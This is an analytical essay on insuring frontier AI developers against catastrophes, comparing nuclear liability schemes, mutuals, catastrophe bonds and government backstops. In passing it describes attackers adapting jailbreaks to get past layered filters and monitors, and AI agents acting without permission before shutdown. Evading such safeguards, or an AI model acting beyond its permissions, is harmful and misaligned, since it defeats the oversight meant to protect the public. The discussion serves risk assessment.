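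Anthropic said in its share prospectus, published on October 26, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. According to the article, Anthropic's directors and officers (D&O) insurance is also getting more expensive, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without a limit.

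The warning about catastrophes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for leaving one out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites a finance professor who says long lists are common. The prospectus passage doesn't show that Anthropic asked for a particular policy and an insurer refused, but it agrees with what the insurers told The Wall Street Journal.

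Investors don't seem to have minded. Bloomberg Law noted in November that they had reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the losses from an uninsured catastrophe would fall mostly on the victims and taxpayers.

A developer that can't buy enough insurance has to pay the remaining claims with its own money. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, together almost 90 times the copyright settlement. But it has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, so a large part of that money isn't spare. A catastrophe would probably also drive away customers and investors just as the claims arrived.

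Large companies often organise this self-insurance through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI has discussed one but said it didn't have one at the time, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive makes a company set money aside, but the group still bears the whole loss. Trout objects that a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its parent. Its underwriters work for the company that wants to release the model, so they are less free to refuse cover than underwriters at an outside insurer.

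The Wall Street Journal reported that some developers buy small specialty policies to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. Such a policy is decent evidence about ordinary errors, but not about catastrophes. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy with a $50 million limit, the most that Munich Re offers, and thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a disaster that uses all of it. That risk adds $50,000 to the insurer's expected annual loss, too little to pay for a serious investigation of a frontier model.

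### What an applicant has to disclose

An insurer offering a larger limit would want the developer's own test results. Underwriters already ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models and how they performed in tests), according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026).

If English law governs the policy, as it may for one bought at Lloyd's, the UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins, without waiting for the insurer to ask. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision on whether to take the risk and on what terms.

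An internal test in which a model gave real help with a biological weapon would very probably meet that definition. The result can be material even if an insurer can't price it, because a prudent insurer might respond with an exclusion or a lower limit. The developer also couldn't excuse non-disclosure by saying its insurance manager didn't know about the test, because under the Act, the company's knowledge includes what its senior managers know and what a reasonable search of its information would have revealed. Senior managers usually decide whether to release a model, so they are likely to have seen the result.

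If the developer leaves the result out, the insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would have refused the risk or offered different terms. Suppose the developer paid $6 million for $300 million of cover and now has a $200 million claim (the figures are invented):

| What the insurer can show | What it may do | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hid the result deliberately or recklessly | Cancel the policy from the start and keep the premium | Nothing |
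| The omission was careless or innocent, and the insurer would have refused cover | Cancel the policy from the start and return the premium | Nothing, apart from the $6 million |
| The omission was careless or innocent, and the insurer would have excluded biological weapons | Treat the exclusion as part of the policy | Nothing on a claim over a biological weapon, $200 million on any other |
| The omission was careless or innocent, and the insurer would have charged $10 million | Reduce the claim in proportion | 60%, or $120 million |

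An insurer would find the last row hard to use for a dangerous capability, because it has to prove what it would have charged, and insurers have no accepted way to turn an evaluation result into a price. It could more easily prove that it would have added an exclusion, for instance by producing the policies it sold to other developers with similar evaluation results.

The duty has two gaps that matter for AI. It applies only when the developer buys or renews the policy, so a developer whose policy renews each January needn't report a March test result until the following January, unless the policy requires earlier notice. The developer also can't disclose results from tests it hasn't run. An insurer can close both gaps by writing the policy to require certain tests and prompt reporting of the results.

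Most American states are more lenient towards applicants, who must answer the insurer's questions truthfully but usually needn't volunteer anything else. Wrong answers can still cost them money. Help Net Security's interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, covers the risk that an answer about governance becomes a warranty, a promise in the policy that the insurer can later use to deny a claim. The British Act stops insurers from using a general declaration to turn every answer on an application into a warranty, but they can still write a specific promise into the policy.

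### Disclosure and lawsuits

Developers also fear that their test results will help the people who sue them. If a developer told an insurer in a letter that its model can help build weapons, the letter would be good evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

Low insurance limits leave developers short of money and also weaken their reason to be candid with insurers. Suppose disclosing a result would raise a developer's chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit by ten percentage points, which adds $500 million to its expected loss. If it has only $300 million of cover, it could rationally hide the result even if it was certain to lose all of that cover for doing so. With $5 billion of cover, it would have far more to lose by hiding the result.

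Ten percentage points is probably too high, however, because an American plaintiff can usually demand the developer's internal test report, so sharing it with the insurer may add little evidence. It would be more damaging if developers stopped writing such reports, just as lawyers in cyber cases sometimes keep an investigator's findings off the record.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, sees the insurer's power to refuse claims as an advantage. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. Sacks suggested that if someone reported a safety issue internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny D&O cover, according to Hindustan Times. The risk of losing their personal protection would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage employees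 from reporting it. An insurer could improve these incentives by denying cover only if executives ignored a report.

### Three layers of nuclear insurance

Most proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from nuclear insurance. In the 1950s, American insurers would offer at most $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and companies didn't want to build reactors without more. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money. From 1975, contributions from reactor operators replaced most of the government's share.

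The system now has three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every operator of a large reactor, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion for about 95 reactors |
| Third | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which is consistent with the contribution per reactor before the 2023 inflation adjustment. A 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs can bring the current total close to $16 billion. Operators pay only after an accident whose damages exceed the first layer, and then at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

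The Act caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate victims. That commitment is vaguer than Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe the third layer as the government's, and it has never been tested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

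The second layer gives operators a reason to watch each other, because a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant.

The Act also makes it simpler to work out whom to sue. Exclusive liability makes one party responsible for a whole class of harm and protects its suppliers from liability. American nuclear law comes close to this by making the operator's cover pay on behalf of almost anyone who is liable, including the maker of a faulty pump. Without such a rule, the operator, the builder and dozens of suppliers would each need a policy against the same accident, and the same few insurers would have to provide them all.

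Supporters of the Act argue that the government's promise gave private insurers the confidence to take on more risk. The first layer, which private insurers cover, has grown from $60 million to $500 million, but $60 million in 1957 was worth more than $500 million today. The amount they cover has not grown in real terms, despite almost 70 years with very few large claims. This suggests that private cover for AI catastrophes may not grow quickly even once the market has some experience.

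### Pricing reactors with few accidents

Trout uses nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price catastrophes with very little data. By the 1970s, he says, insurers estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while the latest government report gave one in 20,000. He thinks the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude.

Which estimate was closer depends on what counts as a serious accident. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five reactors, and the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so there has been about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. By that count, the insurers' estimate was ten times too high and the government's was five times too low. If lesser accidents count too, the insurers' estimate was more accurate. Either way, the insurers overestimated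 the risk, which is the safer error for a company that has to pay the claims.

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by studying the parts that would have to fail. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, and the reactor loses all power once in 25,000 years. Now suppose an inspector finds that both generators draw on the same fuel tank. If this means that the second generator fails one time in five when the first fails, the reactor loses all power once in 2,500 years, ten times as often as first estimated.

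Engineers can make this kind of estimate because they test the generators regularly, and a failed test does little harm. Nuclear insurers send their own engineers to plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. The insurers can get the differences between plants roughly right even if their estimate of the overall accident rate is wrong. For example, an insurer that needs $100 million a year from 100 reactors could charge $800,000 for each of the 50 best-run reactors and $1.2 million for each of the other 50.

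Nuclear insurers also have a good way of dealing with an uncertain overall rate. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer, puts part of each premium into a reserve and refunds what is left after ten years if claims have been low. Operators can therefore pay a cautious price and get some of it back if the insurers were too pessimistic.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a separate insurer, owned by the companies it covers. It pays for damage to their own plants, for decontamination, and for replacement power during a long shutdown. The industry also runs the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors grade each plant. A poor grade can raise the plant's NEIL premium, and the head of a competing company may ask about the grade.

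Trout gives insurers a good deal of credit for the fall in critical safety incidents, which he puts at more than tenfold. The insurers' inspections probably helped, but the federal regulator and the industry's own institute were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much insurance contributed.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI differs from nuclear power in several ways that matter to an underwriter:

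| | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Two main reactor types, in use for decades | New models every few months |
| Causes of failure | Mostly parts that engineers can test separately, and human error | Behaviour that nobody can reliably predict from a model's parts, and attackers who adapt |
| Licensing | One federal agency licenses every power reactor | No American licence to train or release a model |
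| Damage | Mostly near the plant | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Potential members of a pool | Operators of about 95 reactors | A handful of developers |

The biggest obstacle is that AI safeguards and generators fail for different reasons. An underwriter could try the generator calculation on a model with two safeguards, a filter that misses 1 in 50 dangerous requests and a monitor that misses 1 in 50 of those that get through, and arrive at a combined failure rate of 1 in 2,500. But attackers can learn from failed attempts, and one who finds a request that passes the filter can reuse it, improve it against the monitor and share it with others. Even if the combined rate is correct on the day of the test, it might be wrong within a week.

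AI systems are cheap to test, as Trout points out, whereas nobody could deliberately crash reactors to gather data. Early AI insurers therefore have much better data on ordinary failures than early nuclear insurers did, though not on catastrophes.

Inspections of the company probably carry over better than tests of the model. An inspector could check how quickly a developer notices an agent acting without permission, who can shut it down, and whether the shutdown works at night. An agent noticed after five hours has had 60 times as long to do damage as one noticed after five minutes. These procedures also change more slowly than the models do. With only a handful of clients, an insurer could afford to keep engineers at each developer all year, which would be excessive for a retailer's chatbot.

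### A mutual owned by developers

The proposal closest to the nuclear model is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity, and the mutual would inspect its members and fund safety research. Trout and colleagues argue that this would help with research that no company wants to pay for alone because its competitors would also benefit. They expect ordinary insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money.

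NEIL is an imperfect precedent because it mainly insures its members against damage to their own plants, while an AI mutual would mostly pay outsiders whom its members had harmed. The second layer of Price-Anderson is a closer match.

The first difficulty is raising enough money. If five developers wanted a pool of $15 billion, like the nuclear industry's, each would contribute $3 billion, which Anthropic could afford. For a $100 billion catastrophe, such as the worst-case computer worm that Halstead and Righetti considered, each would owe $20 billion, and a smaller developer might go bankrupt. The others would then owe more, at a time when customers and investors might be abandoning the whole industry. Nuclear operators, by contrast, can expect to keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere.

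A mutual also creates moral hazard. If one of five equal members causes a $10 billion loss, it pays $2 billion and the others pay $8 billion. With a captive, it would have paid the full $10 billion. The other four have a strong reason to make sure it is careful, but they can do so only if they know what it is doing.

Inspecting the members of an insurance mutual is harder in AI than in nuclear power. American electricity companies often serve different regions, so they can show each other their control rooms without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the evaluation results an underwriter would most want reveal what an unreleased model can do. The mutual's inspectors would have to keep each developer's results confidential from the other members, who would have to accept charges based on evidence they couldn't see.

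Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control the board. This protects against one reckless company, but it doesn't help if all the members want lenient standards, as they might if each is racing to release its next model. Outside directors and reinsurers with their own money at stake would make the mutual more credible.

The richest developers may not want to join. A company like Google can insure itself through a captive, and would probably be reluctant to share the losses of a less careful start-up. Trout therefore proposes in his longer paper that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes only, and ban pure captives from meeting the requirement. He wants this to produce a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Cyber insurers could lose clients to competitors with shorter application forms, and a single insurer would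 avoid that problem. But it would also have no competitors' prices to check its own against, and a mistake in its inspections would affect every developer.

If developers refuse to form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government push insurers into a joint pool. He admits that premiums would be higher and relations more hostile.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put, say, $500 million into a trust and earn interest well above the usual rate, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. Because the trust holds the money from the start, victims don't depend on whether an insurer or a competitor can still pay.

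This security is expensive because the bond ties up a dollar for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Covering a $100 billion loss would take 200 bonds of $500 million each.

Some researchers hope that the price of the bonds would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If a bond paid eight percentage points more than a safe investment, that would suggest investors put the yearly chance of losing everything at about 8% at most. Their actual estimate could be far lower, because they also want to be paid for uncertainty and for holding a bond that is hard to sell. Trout and colleagues add that the developer knows much more than the investors, who would need the same costly assessment as an underwriter. The bond therefore can't replace an evaluation.

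A catastrophe bond also needs a clear definition of the disaster. A hurricane bond can depend on wind speed at a weather station, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI catastrophe. If the trigger were $10 billion of damage "caused by" a model, investors and the developer could spend years arguing over whether the model or a human attacker had caused it.

### A government backstop

Some industry officials have asked the US government to cover the largest liabilities, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop modelled on Price-Anderson but introduce it in stages. Trout and colleagues also favour having private insurers and developers pay first, with the government covering only what remains.

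The best argument for government insurance is that the government already carries this risk. It would surely step in after a disaster that bankrupted a developer, as everyone expects, yet developers pay nothing and accept no conditions in return. If the government formally committed to helping, it could require security measures, openness about safety and a premium.

A backstop that isn't properly priced subsidises the riskiest activity. If there is a 0.1% chance per year of a $500 billion loss above the private layers, the backstop is worth $500 million a year. At 0.01% it is worth $50 million, and at 1%, $5 billion. The government is no better able than an insurer to tell which of these probabilities is right. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but a backstop for very rare disasters will look profitable until the first one happens. They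 also cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme created after September 11, 2001, which they call a straight subsidy, produced moral hazard.

The private layers therefore have to be large enough to hurt the companies that pay them. A developer that pays the first $500 million and leaves the rest to the government has little reason to treat a $1 trillion disaster differently from a $1 billion one. If it shared a second layer of $15 billion with its competitors, they would at least have a reason to care about the $1 billion disaster.

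Lawmakers would also have to decide who is liable. Exclusive liability for an AI catastrophe would probably fall on the developer, since it knows the most about the model. That suits a model the developer runs on its own computers much better than one anyone can freely download, because a criminal can remove the downloaded model's safeguards and the developer can't switch it off.

Scholars also disagree about punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Limiting them would make losses easier to predict and insure. Trout and colleagues report that the law professor Gabriel Weil wants to expand them instead, so that developers pay for near misses. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $10 billion, Weil's approach could add about $100 million for the disaster that didn't happen. This would give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes too large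 for them to pay for, but courts would have to estimate the probability of such catastrophes, which underwriters can't do.

### Scores from classified tests

Governments test whether some frontier models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, and keep many of the details secret. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government providing a backstop could give insurers summary scores from these tests. They say the scores would feed directly into pricing, and that no private evaluator could produce them.

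The second claim is more convincing than the first. A government score would partly solve the problem Pocock raised about restricted models. It would also help developers that aren't allowed to share a classified result themselves. As with other capability findings, though, an insurer could use the score to set exclusions and capital, and perhaps to rank developers, but not to calculate a premium.

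A summary also leaves out the details an underwriter would most want. If a model scores "high", the insurer can't tell whether the testers switched off its safeguards, how many times they tried, or whether the developer has since changed the model, and it can't hire another tester to check. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed may be tempted to score generously.

The scores might not stay secret for long. If every insurer withdrew biological cover from one developer in the same week, outsiders could guess the result. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing scores with only one insurer, such as the proposed mutual, on fixed dates.

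### Audits required by law

Laws could give insurers another source of evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but doesn't require an audit. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required one.

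As with certificates for AI agents, a pass from an auditor is less useful to an insurer than the measurements behind it, especially if the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own framework. An underwriter would also want to know the model version, the test conditions, and how long the developer took to detect and stop past incidents.

Even a compliance audit can help an insurer set the terms of a policy. The insurer could make cover depend on the developer keeping its published promises, and let the auditor decide whether it had. This would cost the insurer less than running its own inspection, and the developer would find the result harder to dispute. It could also reduce moral hazard, since a developer that dropped a safeguard after buying the policy would risk losing its cover.

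Insurers also need to see the full report. Under the California law, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. An underwriter could use those to track the number of incidents across the industry, but to compare Anthropic with OpenAI it would have to ask each developer for the original reports and any audit. If English law governs the policy, a developer would probably have to disclose a bad audit without being asked.
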